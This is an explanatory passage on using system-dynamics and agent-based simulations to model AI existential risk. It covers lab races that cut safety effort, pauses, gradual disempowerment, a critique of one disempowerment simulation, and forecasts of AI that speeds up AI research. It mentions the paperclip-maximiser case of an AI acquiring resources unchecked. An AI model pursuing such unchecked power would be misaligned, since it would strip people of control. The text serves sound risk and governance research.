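# System-dynamics and agent-based models of existential risk from AI: what they can express about competition and governance

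## What system-dynamics and agent-based models are

System-dynamics models and agent-based models are two kinds of computer simulation. A system-dynamics model tracks totals, such as all the computing power in the world, and how they raise or lower one another. An agent-based model tracks separate decision-makers, each following its own rule, and their combined actions produce the overall result. Epidemiologists and economists have used both for decades. Some researchers now use them to study existential risk from artificial intelligence, which is the risk that advanced AI leads to human extinction or to some other permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become.

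Much of that interest comes from worry about a race, meaning a competition in which arriving first is worth more than arriving later, so developers sacrifice safety for speed. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, argues that regulating AI sensibly first requires understanding how such a competition would run and how a given rule would change it, and that dynamic-systems and agent-based models are suited to this. There is no record of past AI catastrophes, but a model can work out what a set of assumptions implies, which is often hard to do in one's head.

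### Stocks, flows and feedback loops

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, and a flow is the rate at which it changes. In *Some Basic Concepts in System Dynamics*, Forrester (2009), the engineer who founded the field, gives water in a bathtub as a simple example of a stock and a person's reputation as a less obvious one, since good and bad actions raise and lower it over time. Safety knowledge is also a stock. Research adds to it, and it may shrink as AI systems change and old methods stop working on them.

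A feedback loop is a chain of causes that returns to its start. A reinforcing loop amplifies any change and, left alone, produces exponential growth, as when better AI speeds up AI research and faster research makes better AI. A balancing loop opposes change. For example, accidents might alarm the public and prompt regulation, which might slow deployment until accidents become rarer.

Delays decide how well a balancing loop works. Suppose regulators perceive a danger d that trails the true danger x. Costa-Alves, Gourdain and Gallard (2026), in *Numerical Optimization in System Dynamics Models*, give the standard form for such a lag:

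dd/dt = (x − d)/τ

Here τ is the length of the delay. If the true danger jumps from 0 to 1 and τ is twelve months, perceived danger is 0.63 after a year and 0.86 after two. A regulator acting on d is too lax while danger rises and stays strict for a while after it has fallen. A complete model has one such equation for each stock, and the computer solves them in small time steps. At each step, it adds the flow times the length of the step to the old stock.

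System dynamics grew out of a staffing problem. In *The beginning of system dynamics*, Forrester recalls talking with people from General Electric after he joined MIT's management school in 1956. Their household appliance plants sometimes ran three or four shifts, then laid off half the staff a few years later. He asked how the company made its hiring and inventory decisions, then simulated them by hand, week by week. He found that the company's own policies could make employment swing even when incoming orders stayed constant. Lane (2022), in *Fons et origo*, calls Forrester's book *Industrial Dynamics* (1961) the founding work of the field. The field's most famous product is World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*.

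One of Forrester's later results shows why people build these models. When he added a free and perfectly effective job-training programme to his model of a city, unemployment went up. It took him a day to find out why. Businesses in the model had stopped doing their own training, surplus skilled workers had slid back into the unskilled pool, and the programme had drawn in unemployed people from elsewhere. Someone proposing an AI safety subsidy might want to know whether labs would respond by cutting their own safety budgets, and a model without that feedback loop cannot represent that response.

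### Agents, decision rules and repeated runs

*Advancing the Art of Simulation in the Social Sciences* (Axelrod, 2003) describes agent-based models as having many agents who interact with little or no central direction. The agents can be people, firms, government agencies or nations (Axelrod and Tesfatsion, *On-Line Guide for Newcomers to ABM*). Each agent has a decision rule that turns what it observes into an action. Many models also specify a network that determines who observes or affects whom.

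*Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971) describes the classic agent-based model, which can be run without a computer. Schelling set out 35 stars and 35 zeros in random order along a line. Any star or zero with fewer than four of its own kind among its eight nearest neighbours moves to a spot where it has enough. An even mixture would satisfy everyone's preferences, but rules like this one produce far more separation than those preferences require. Schelling concluded that one usually cannot infer individual motives from the collective pattern. The same caution applies to AI, where a race between developers would not prove that any of them wanted one.

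Axelrod's best-known simulations were tournaments between strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do badly if both betray. Other researchers took up the format. *A tournament of party decision rules* (Fowler and Laver, 2008), for example, compared rules for choosing a political party's positions in a tournament.

Most agent-based models contain chance events, so two runs with identical settings can end differently. Axelrod recommends several dozen runs, each with a different random seed (the number that starts the computer's sequence of random draws), to learn which results are typical. That is too few for rare outcomes, since a catastrophe with a 2 percent chance per run would be missing from a set of forty runs about 45 percent of the time.

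### One race, written twice

In an invented example, three labs start with equal AI capability and develop it for two years. Two labs spend 20 percent of their effort on safety, and the third spends 2 percent. Each lab spends the rest on capability, which grows each month by 5 percent times the share of effort spent on it.

The models represent danger as a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. The probability of a catastrophe within a year is one minus the product of the chances of getting through each month. At a hazard of 1 percent a month, the chance of getting through all twelve months is 0.99¹² = 0.886, so the chance of a catastrophe within the year is 11.4 percent. Adding the monthly hazards would give 12 percent, which is close enough here, but at 10 percent a month it would give 120 percent, which is impossible,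 instead of the correct 72 percent.

Suppose a lab at 2 percent safety effort has a hazard of 1 percent a month, and each additional 3 percentage points of effort halves that hazard. A lab at 20 percent effort has then halved its hazard six times, to 1/64 of a percent a month.

The system-dynamics version holds only the average safety effort, s, which is 14 percent. Average capability C is one stock. The probability P that no catastrophe has yet happened is another, and the hazard drains it:

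dC/dt = 0.05 (1 − s) C

dP/dt = −h P, with h = 3 × 0.01 × 2^(−(s − 0.02)/0.03)

The factor of 3 is there because there are three labs. With s at 14 percent, h comes to 0.19 percent a month.

In the agent-based version, each lab has its own capability and safety effort. Every month the program updates each lab's capability and draws a random number for it, and a catastrophe occurs if the number falls below that lab's hazard. The program repeats the two-year simulation thousands of times and counts the catastrophes. The combined hazard is now 1.03 percent a month, and 97 percent of it comes from the careless lab.

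So far the labs ignore one another, so the model captures little of the competition between them. We can add a rule that a lab cuts its safety effort by one percentage point, to a minimum of 2 percent, if it ended the previous month with a rival more than 5 percent ahead. The careless lab's capability grows by 4.9 percent a month, compared with 4.0 percent for the others. Its lead passes 5 percent at the end of the sixth month, and the careful labs then start cutting their safety effort. By month 24, all three labs are at 2 percent and the combined hazard is about 3 percent a month.

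| Version | Catastrophe within one year | Within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Average lab only | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| Three separate labs, fixed safety effort | 11.7% | 22.0% |
| Three separate labs, followers cut safety | 11.9% | 28.7% |

The average-only version cannot produce the bottom row because it doesn't distinguish a leading lab from those behind it. The result also depends on the network. If the careless lab worked in secret, the other two would never see its lead and never cut, and the two-year figure would return to 22.0 percent.

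The gap between the top two rows comes from the shape of the hazard curve. Because the curve is steep at low effort and flat at high effort, two careful labs cannot make up for a careless one. The average would give the right answer if the hazard fell in a straight line as effort rose, or if labs shared all their safety work, because then only the total would count. The example assumes that most of the risk comes from the least careful developer, and someone building a real model would have to argue for that assumption.

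Differential equations are not the problem either, because a modeller could give the careless lab its own stock and recover the other rows of the table. Rahmandad and Sterman (2007), in *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion*, argue more generally that the two kinds of model are regions in one space of assumptions, and that modellers who use differential equations routinely add compartments to capture differences between individuals. This is easy with three labs, but with fifty labs, all different and all watching one another, the modeller would in effect be writing an agent-based model in a more laborious form.

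The best controlled comparison here of how much accuracy averaging loses concerns disease. Rahmandad and Sterman took a standard epidemic model, built an agent-based version with 200 people and the same parameters, and ran that version 1,000 times under each of ten combinations of network and individual variation. In one of the less uniform cases, where a few people had very many contacts, infections peaked on average after 44 days at 23.9 percent of the population. The averaged model put the peak at 48 days and 27.1 percent. That difference is small compared with the random variation between runs, 95 percent of which peaked between day 4 and day 75. But in seven of the ten conditions, the averaged model's figure for how many people eventually fell ill lay outside the 95 percent range of the agent-based runs. They also cite earlier work in which the differences practically vanished for uniform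 populations above 100. An AI race has only a handful of leading developers, and they are not uniform, so it is the kind of case where averaging is least safe.

An averaged model can fit data well even when its assumptions are wrong. Calibration means choosing a model's numerical values so that its output matches data or stated judgements, typically by minimising the squared differences between the two. Rahmandad and Sterman calibrated the averaged model to 2,000 of their agent-based epidemics. The fit was excellent in every condition (median R² above 0.985, where 1 is a perfect fit), even though the model's assumptions were wrong in nearly all of them. The estimated parameters had shifted to compensate for the missing structure. Rahmandad and Sterman warn that a model fitted in this way may still mispredict the effects of a policy.

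The average-only model can be calibrated to the three labs by scaling up its hazard until it also gives a first-year risk of 11.7 percent. Two policies could each add 12 points of safety effort in total. A minimum standard would raise the careless lab from 2 to 14 percent, while a subsidy would raise each careful lab from 20 to 26 percent. Both raise the average to 18 percent, so the calibrated average-only model gives a first-year risk of 4.8 percent for either policy. The model with separate labs and fixed effort gives 1.1 percent under the minimum standard and 11.4 percent under the subsidy.

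### How both differ from a game solved on paper

Game theory is another way to model a race. A game lists the players, their choices and the payoff each player gets from every combination of choices. Suppose two labs get 3 each if both are careful and 1 each if both are careless. If only one is careless, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each lab does better by being careless, whatever the other does (5 beats 3, and 1 beats 0). Both therefore end up careless with 1 each, although both would prefer to get 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and the result is an equilibrium because neither lab can gain by changing its choice alone.

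Solving this game required no simulation. Axelrod classes this kind of reasoning as deduction, and suggests that scholars assume rational players mainly because doing so so often makes deduction possible, whether or not they find the assumption realistic. But the solution of a simple game like this one gives only the end point. It doesn't show how long the labs take to become careless or what happens in the meantime. When agents adapt by trial and error instead of calculating, deduction often fails and researchers need simulation instead.

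In practice the three methods overlap a good deal. A game can supply the payoffs in an agent-based model, so that labs choose their safety effort by what it earns them and not by a fixed rule like the one above. Evolutionary game theory goes further and lets strategies spread according to how well they pay. If x is the share of careful labs in a very large population playing the game above, the standard replicator equation gives

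dx/dt = −x (1 − x)(1 + x)

and carefulness dies out from any starting mixture short of unanimity. Here x is a stock and the right-hand side is its flow, so the game has turned into a very small system-dynamics model.

Researchers often run the same games as agent-based simulations. Han uses both methods, including for competition between AI developers. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) compares the average of 40 agent-based runs with the replicator solution of the same contest. The two methods can give different results when the population is finite. Adami, Schossau and Hintze (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Theory using Agent-based Methods*, show this with a version of rock-paper-scissors. In the equations for an infinite population, the three strategies cycle endlessly, each dominating in turn. In a simulation with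 1,024 agents and no mutation, a strategy that dies out never comes back, so one of the three takes over permanently, and chance determines which. They conclude that simulations can handle cases that the equations cannot, but that the mathematics is needed to check the simulations. With only three AI labs, one company changing its mind changes the share of careful developers by about 33 percentage points.

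## Choosing the pathway, the boundary and the kind of model

In the three-lab example, catastrophe was an event that either happened in a given month or didn't. Many people who worry about AI have something slower in mind, and some don't expect a single event. So the modeller must first choose a pathway, the causal sequence from present conditions to an existential catastrophe. That choice determines what the model must contain and, to some extent, which kind of model will work.

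### One abrupt event or many smaller harms

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. Decisive risk is the possibility that a single abrupt, large-scale event causes the catastrophe. Her example is the paperclip maximiser, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Each gain in computing power helps the AI acquire more, and no balancing loop is strong enough to stop it.

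Accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that wear down society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have ruined public debate, and surveillance has eroded trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and countries too distrustful to coordinate drift into war.

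A model of decisive risk can be small. It needs capability, safety effort, a hazard rate and an irreversible end state. The modeller has to represent accurately who reaches dangerous capability first and how careful they are when they do. Modelling the rest of society matters much less, because on this pathway a single AI system quickly affects all of it.

Accumulative risk needs a stock of resilience, flows that erode and rebuild it, and shocks whose effect depends on how much is left. A minimal invented version is

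dR/dt = 0.2 R (1 − R) − 0.01 n

where R is resilience (1 means intact), time is in years, and n is the number of separate AI-related harms, each of which removes one percentage point of resilience a year. Society repairs itself fastest when R is one half. With one harm, R settles at 95 percent. With four it settles at 72 percent and with five at 50 percent. A sixth harm exceeds the fastest possible rate of repair, and R then falls from 1 to zero in about 51 years, although no single harm looked dangerous.

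The same equation shows how large a triggering event must be to start a slide that repair cannot reverse. With one harm, a sudden shock would have to remove more than 89 points of resilience, while with four harms a shock of 45 points is enough.

All of this depends on the repair term. If repair were proportional to the damage, at 0.2 (1 − R), six harms would leave resilience at 70 percent, and it would take twenty to bring it to zero. Anyone modelling this pathway therefore has to defend their assumption about how societies recover, and there is little evidence yet to support one. Kasirzadeh calls for system-dynamics simulations of her hypothesis and lists validation against historical data and the search for early warning signals as open problems.

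She also considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread fast, but not that the world would fail to recover, and the accumulative pathway requires both.

### Losing influence without a collapse

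In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a pathway that doesn't need a collapse. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. In the United States, labour receives about 60 percent of GDP, and consumer spending is about 70 percent.

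If AI replaces most workers, the second reason disappears and the first gets weaker. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Firms that keep humans in charge lose business to firms that don't. People stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which makes AI more likely to take it over. The losses also spread from one system to another, since companies can use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

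GDP might rise the whole time. Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for a world in which people remain well off but control a shrinking share of the economy. A modeller who measured success by output would count this world as a success. The modeller needs a stock of human influence for each of the three systems, linked so that a loss in one reduces the others. A hazard rate is of little use here because the catastrophe may not happen at any particular moment.

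The crucial assumption is how much human influence depends on human labour. A modeller who thinks that elections and property rights would protect people even if nobody needed their work will make that link weak, and the model will produce a mild outcome, while one who agrees with Kulveit and colleagues will make it strong. Simulation can show how much the strength of the link matters, but estimates of that strength have to come from history or political science.

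Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, uses "structural risk" to mean the dynamics that arise as advanced AI develops within a wider society, including incentives, imbalances of power and chain reactions. These dynamics can begin with the social structure, as when a company releases an undertested model because a rival is close behind, or with the AI system, as in Kilian's example of social media algorithms that shift political opinion. He puts harmful feedback loops between the two in a separate category because he thinks they can be the main drivers of catastrophe.

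Structural risk is more a claim about the causes of the other pathways than a separate pathway. Competition could push a lab into deploying the system that causes a decisive catastrophe, and it could also speed up the replacement of workers. If Kilian is right, the pressure to cut safety has to arise inside the model, and the modeller can't simply set safety effort to a low value.

### Drawing the boundary with XLRM

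The model's boundary separates what the model computes from what the modeller supplies. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) gives a reason to put regulation inside the boundary. Rules change the incentives and information of the people they govern, often after a delay, and they can move harm to places with weaker monitoring instead of removing it. If the modeller supplies developers' behaviour, the model will usually make regulation look better than it is.

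XLRM is a checklist for setting the boundary, developed in RAND Corporation research on decisions under deep uncertainty. X stands for outside uncertainties, L for policy levers, R for the relations that connect the other three, and M for the measures of success. Suppose two states are considering a pause in AI development. The pause is a common rule, meaning one limit that binds every developer at once. State A, which has commissioned the model, has two of the leading labs, and state B has one.

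| Part | Entries for the pause |
|---|---|
| X: outside uncertainties | How steeply the hazard rises with capability; how much safety knowledge a year of pause produces; how often inspectors catch secret training; how fast algorithms improve during the pause |
| L: policy levers | What triggers the pause; how long it lasts; the limit on capability or computing power; the inspection budget; the penalty for cheating |
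| R: relations | Equations for capability, safety knowledge and hazard; each lab's decision rule for safety effort; each state's decision rule for staying in the pause |
| M: measures of success | The chance of catastrophe; the delay to AI's benefits; the gap between the labs when the pause ends |

State B's decision to comply is the hardest entry to place. It belongs under R, so that state B responds to the odds of getting caught. Under X, state B would have a fixed chance of cheating, which no amount of inspection could reduce. The decision would be a lever if state B had commissioned the model, but state A doesn't control it. Exploratory modelling varies the entries under X, running the model over many combinations of assumptions to find policies that work well across many of them.

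A model's outcome measures need to be chosen as carefully as its equations. Suppose that without a pause the labs reach dangerous capability in year 3, and that the hazard is 4 percent a year from then on. The chance of catastrophe by year 10, when the simulation ends, is 24.9 percent. A two-year pause delays the start of the dangerous period to year 5. If nobody learns anything about safety in the meantime, the figure still falls to 18.5 percent, but only because the pause has pushed two years of danger past the end of the simulation.

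If the modeller counts the first seven years after the labs reach dangerous capability, a pause in which researchers learn nothing leaves the risk at 24.9 percent. A pause that cuts the hazard to 3 percent a year lowers it to 19.2 percent. Delay may still be valuable in itself, since people live longer before the danger starts, but a single number for "risk by year 10" combines that benefit with the benefit of making AI safer.

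### Matching the form to the question

Once the relations are written down, the modeller can choose between system dynamics, agent-based modelling and a hybrid, in which separate agents act on shared stocks. In a hybrid model of the pause, the labs and states could be agents, while published safety knowledge and the world supply of AI chips could be stocks. The ratings below are rough, and a modeller can work around most of the weaknesses with extra effort.

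| Feature | System dynamics | Agent-based | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays | Good: one extra equation for each | Fair: each agent needs a memory | Good |
| Accumulation | Good: stocks are the basic unit | Fair: possible, but the loops are harder to see | Good |
| Unequal actors | Poor beyond a handful | Good | Good |
| Strategic foresight | Poor | Poor, unless agents can plan ahead | Poor, unless agents can plan ahead |
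| Single shocks | Poor if later events depend on them | Good, given enough runs | Good, given enough runs |
| Networks | Poor | Good | Good |

The earlier equation for the probability that no catastrophe has yet occurred handles a final shock well, because nothing comes after it. A warning accident, however, changes what follows, because regulators tighten the rules only in the histories where it happens. An averaged model gives every history slightly tighter rules, which matches neither case.

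Strategic foresight is hard to represent in any kind of model. A lab that expects a pause next year may rush to train its largest model now. A decision rule based only on last month's gap between labs cannot produce this rush, and a rule that labs speed up before a pause builds the rush in as an assumption.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) shows what a model with two equations and no foresight can express. One equation tracks a defender's stock of prevention, and the other tracks the means of attack available to an adversary. Each side keeps its effort constant, so the outcome depends on which side of a dividing line the system starts, with the defender containing the hazard on one side and the hazard growing out of control on the other. The paper leaves open the full game, in which each side would adjust its effort to what the other was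 doing, and that adjustment is a large part of what one wants to know about an AI race.

A hybrid is a less safe choice than it looks from the table, because it has more assumptions to justify, runs more slowly, and makes the cause of a surprising result harder to find. For a decisive race between three labs, a small agent-based model is probably enough. Gradual disempowerment concerns whole economies and states over decades, so system dynamics is the natural place to start. Accumulative risk is the strongest case for a hybrid, because slow erosion and sudden shocks both matter. Ecology is another source of equations. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from ecological models of populations and ecosystems.

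### A simulation of gradual disempowerment

System dynamicists have written little about existential risk from AI. The International System Dynamics Conference's *Conference Proceedings* (2025) list papers on AI's effects on inequality and unemployment, on the energy demand of data centres, and on cyber risk management, but no title mentions existential risk from AI. The *Conference Proceedings* (2026) come somewhat closer, with a paper by Timothy Clancy and Asmeret Naugle on how nations' control of AI agents might affect strategic competition, and one by Mehdi Mounsif on "delegation treadmills" in the adoption of generative AI.

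*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates an existential pathway. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slow, invisible dangers. Sahoo argues that AI systems that select which information gets attention will make this worse. In this account, institutions will then devote their money and experts to emergencies, lose the ability to plan ahead, and hand more decisions to AI. Officials who no longer make decisions lose the skill to challenge the AI's recommendations, so they delegate even more.

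The model has three variables. C is human decision-making capacity, meaning the ability of institutions to contest and change what the AI recommends. D is delegation, the share of decisions about resources that AI makes without human deliberation. S is salience, or how strongly AI systems amplify whatever is grabbing attention. The equations are

C(t+1) = C(t) × [1 − δ D(t) − α u(t)]

D(t) = f(S(t), 1/C(t))

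where u is 1 in a year when human capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ, the yearly loss from full delegation, at 8 percent, and α, the yearly loss from disuse, at 9 percent. Delegation rises with salience and as capacity falls. Below some threshold of capacity, Sahoo argues, rebuilding it would cost more than institutions would rationally pay, so the loss is irreversible.

In the baseline, institutions reach that threshold after about 18 years. Standard remedies, such as registers through which people can contest AI decisions, delay this to about 25 years, and protected budgets for long-term institutions delay it to about 38. Only a full redesign, which adds mandatory human deliberation and barriers between the economic, political and cultural systems, keeps capacity above the threshold and lets it recover. When Sahoo varies the two loss rates, institutions reach the threshold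 after 40 to 50 years with the slowest pair (3 and 2 percent) and after 8 to 12 with the fastest (15 percent each). Sahoo calls the result robust because the endpoint is the same each time.

But the first equation guarantees that endpoint. Each year the program multiplies capacity by a number that is never greater than 1, so capacity cannot rise. As long as institutions keep delegating a fixed minimum share of decisions, capacity goes to zero from any starting point. Changing δ and α affects only how fast it gets there. The equations also cannot produce the recovery that Sahoo reports for the full redesign, because they have no term that adds capacity.

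The outcome depends heavily on this. Suppose that training and recruitment restore 5 percent of the missing capacity each year, while delegation is complete and human capacity always goes unused. Capacity then settles at 0.05/(0.05 + 0.17), or 23 percent of its original level. Sahoo gives no value for the threshold, but under the same worst-case conditions the baseline timing of 15 to 20 years implies one between 2 and 6 percent. So a fairly modest rate of recovery keeps institutions well above the threshold. Sahoo might reply that myopic institutions won't pay for even that much training. That could be true, but it is the claim in dispute, and the simulation doesn't test it.

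Other results are hard to check because Sahoo doesn't specify the function f or the path of salience. With complete delegation and constant disuse, a threshold that takes 15 to 20 years to reach in the baseline would take 54 to 73 years at the slowest loss rates, not 40 to 50. Some path of rising salience might close the gap. The equations also have no terms for the remedies, so a reader can't reproduce the 25- and 38-year figures. Sahoo says in the abstract that the simulations demonstrate the mechanisms at work across economic, political and cultural systems, but the equations have no separate variables for those systems.

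The loss rates have weak support as well. For α, Sahoo cites studies in which people lose 10 to 20 percent of a cognitive skill per month without practice, though one of the works cited for this figure is titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. The monthly loss compounds to 72 to 93 percent a year, which Sahoo scales to 8 to 12 percent for institutions without explaining how.

The only evidence from outside the model about whether capacity recovers is a study of the US federal budget. Sahoo finds that spending on prevention and long-term planning, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered from the financial crisis. Sahoo also reports that this spending fell from 86 to 52 percent of total federal spending, but that total is trillions of dollars, so the percentages must be shares of prevention and emergency spending combined.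 The decline fits the theory, but it would also fit ordinary changes in political priorities, and it involved no delegation to AI. Spending is also a rough measure of capacity, because an agency can lose money and keep its experts.

So the simulation's results mostly follow from its premises and add little evidence that disempowerment is likely. The simulation is still useful as a precise statement of a hypothesis, because it shows which quantity to measure first. If institutions that have handed over decisions usually rebuild their expertise within a few years, the baseline forecast is wrong. Sahoo proposes indicators that could help test this, including how long policy experts stay in prevention roles and how often people challenge AI recommendations. Sahoo acknowledges that a proper test would need more than 30 years of data from many institutions, and that treating salience as an outside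 input leaves out people who deliberately stir up outrage.

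## Representing the growth of AI capability

In the three-lab example, a lab's capability grew by 5 percent a month times its effort, however good its AI already was. That rule leaves out the feedback loop that worries many forecasters most, in which AI helps build better AI. To include it, a modeller has to decide what AI contributes to research, what else research needs, and how much harder progress gets once the easy improvements have been found.

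Thomas Kwa's model represents the growth of AI capability with eight parameters. It appeared in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), published by METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and meant it as a simpler, more cautious alternative to the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters.

### Research output and the automation bottleneck

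Kwa's formula for research output, R, is

R = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ

where L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how strongly output responds to labour and to computing power.

The term L/(1 − f) represents the bottleneck. Suppose 100 researchers divide their time evenly among 100 necessary tasks. AI takes over 50 of the tasks and does them so fast that they never hold up the rest. The researchers move to the other 50, which now have two people each and go twice as fast. The whole project also goes twice as fast, because it can't go faster than its slowest part. Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law.

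| Share of tasks automated | Labour multiplied by | Research output multiplied by (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.33 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.15 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.58 |
| 99% | 100 | 2.51 |

A hundredfold gain in labour raises output only about 2.5 times because extra researchers get in each other's way and because experiments need computers as well as people. Kwa allows α to range from about 0.1 to 0.35. At 0.35, 99 percent automation raises output fivefold.

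Computing power matters much more. A typical value of ζ is 0.7, and Kwa assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, which by itself almost doubles research output every year. Going from no automation to 99 percent therefore raises research output by less than a year and a half of growth in computing power does. By 2035, computing power in Kwa's schedule has grown roughly a thousandfold, which multiplies research output by more than 100, while fourteen times as many researchers and 99 percent automation together multiply it by about 4.

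### Diminishing returns and the S-curve

Research output improves software efficiency, S, which is how much more developers get out of the same computing power thanks to better algorithms:

dS/dt = R × S^(1 − β)

Dividing both sides by S gives a growth rate of R/S^β, so β measures how quickly progress gets harder. If β is 0.5, then after a fourfold gain in efficiency the same research output produces half the growth rate. Kwa sets the initial growth rate of S at fivefold a year. With the same β and constant research output, S would grow 3.3-fold in the first year, 2.1-fold in the second and 1.7-fold in the third. Research output would have to grow 2.2-fold each year to keep S growing fivefold.

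The last equation closes the loop. The product CS is called effective compute, and it serves as the model's single measure of capability. The automated share rises with it along an S-curve:

f = 1/(1 + (E/CS)^v)

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of all research tasks, and v sets how readily gains in capability turn into automation. Across Kwa's range for v, going from 50 to 73 percent automation takes a 4.5-fold to 67-fold increase in effective compute, and going from 50 to 99 percent takes a thousandfold to 240-million-fold increase. At the initial growth rate of 13-fold a year (5 times 2.6), the rise to 99 percent would take 2.7 to 7.5 years. The curve never reaches 100 percent, so people are always the bottleneck.

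### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Kwa's equations don't produce the explosion that people often associate with AI that builds AI. If computing power and staff both stop growing, software progress slows down. Each 1 percent gain in S raises research output, through automation, by at most αv percent, while diminishing returns reduce the growth rate by β percent. The largest αv in Kwa's ranges is 0.23 and the smallest β is 0.3, so diminishing returns outweigh the gain from automation throughout those ranges.

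Kwa's median forecast is still 99 percent automation in 2032, but it depends on growth in computing power and staff, which Kwa sets as inputs. This matters for governance because freezing both would slow software progress in every version of the model, although the parameter ranges Kwa chose guarantee that result.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the labour term in Kwa's formula may be too weak. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the AI developer Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. This implies that AI alone sped up progress about 1.7 times. With α at 0.2, the formula gives that speed-up only if labour rises 14-fold, which requires AI to be doing 93 percent of research tasks. With α at 0.35, the required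 share is 78 percent. Both shares are higher than Kwa's estimate of 25 to 50 percent for January 2026.

Automation may have advanced very quickly, or labour may count for more than Kwa assumed. AI might also help in ways the formula omits, such as by suggesting better experiments. Outsiders can't tell which of these is true. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company redacted the most important evidence. METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to the blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

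### A separate stage for research judgement

The AI Futures Model comes from the AI Futures Project, which also produced the *AI 2027* scenario. It uses the same equation for diminishing returns but breaks research into more parts. Human and AI programmers produce coding labour, which together with computing power determines how many experiments the company can run. The model multiplies that number by research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.

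The coding stage has a weaker bottleneck than Kwa's. Its S-curve levels off at 105 percent by default, so AI eventually reaches 100 percent and leaves no coding task for humans. Kwa finds the 105 percent figure somewhat arbitrary. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) defend a ceiling above 100 percent because it would be unrealistic for humans to stay better at some important coding tasks forever.

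The model also lets plentiful work on one task make up slightly for scarce work on another. The usual formula for this has a parameter ρ, which the model sets at −2 (Kwa's assumption corresponds to minus infinity). If AI labour on automated tasks is unlimited, the labour multiplier becomes (1/(1 − f))^1.5, and 99 percent automation multiplies coding labour by 1,000 instead of 100. The model then takes roughly the square root of this, which gives about 32, because many programmers working in parallel achieve less than a few working faster.

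Coding labour then meets a second bottleneck, computing power. In Kwa's formula, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power, but in the AI Futures Model, a fixed supply of it limits experiments even with unlimited programmers. A fixed staff also limits progress in that model, and Eli Lifland, one of its developers, told Kwa that unlimited computing power shouldn't give unlimited progress in that case. Kwa doesn't find such progress so implausible. He adds that the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold over the relevant period, so the choice of formula hardly affects his results. That argument is weaker for a model in which AI takes over coding completely and labour becomes far more plentiful.

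Research taste can produce the explosion that Kwa's equations rule out. Suppose that AI has fully taken over research, computing power is constant, and taste grows as effective compute to the power m. Software efficiency S then grows at a rate proportional to S^(m − β), so each doubling takes 2^(β − m) times as long as the one before. If β is 0.5 and m is 0.4, each doubling takes 7 percent longer than the last, and after ten doublings the next takes twice as long as the first. If m is 0.6 instead, each doubling takes 7 percent less time, and after ten doublings the next takes half as long as the first. Lifland's estimates for the December 2025 version put m above β in 38 percent of simulations, and in those cases a freeze on computing power alone would not stop the acceleration.

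Taste is therefore the main factor in takeoff, the period from AI that automates AI programming to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. Kwa's model doesn't include this period, and he doesn't use the model to forecast takeoff.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a delay to its simulation, so that a better algorithm improves the leading AI only after the company trains a model with it. Earlier versions skipped this step. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the change makes very fast takeoffs less likely. It also lets users test policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development.

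The same update includes a much simpler forecast that is close to Kwa's. It defines uplift as the factor by which AI speeds up programmers and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Rearranging Kwa's S-curve gives almost the same rule, because 1/(1 − f) = 1 + (CS/E)^v. At Kwa's initial growth rates, the excess over 1 doubles every 5 to 14 months. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the developers, estimates a doubling time of 5 months for coding. He starts from an uplift of 2 and expects full automation of coding at an uplift of about 20, which would take a little over 21 months at that pace.

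### Reinvesting AI's output in the economy

Where Kwa and the AI Futures Project supply the growth of computing power from outside, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) lets the model determine it. Epoch AI is a research organisation that studies trends in AI. In GATE, an imaginary planner runs the world economy and divides its output among consumption, AI hardware, hardware research, software research and other capital, so as to give people the most valuable stream of consumption over time. The stock of hardware, Q, follows

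dQ/dt = I × H − δQ

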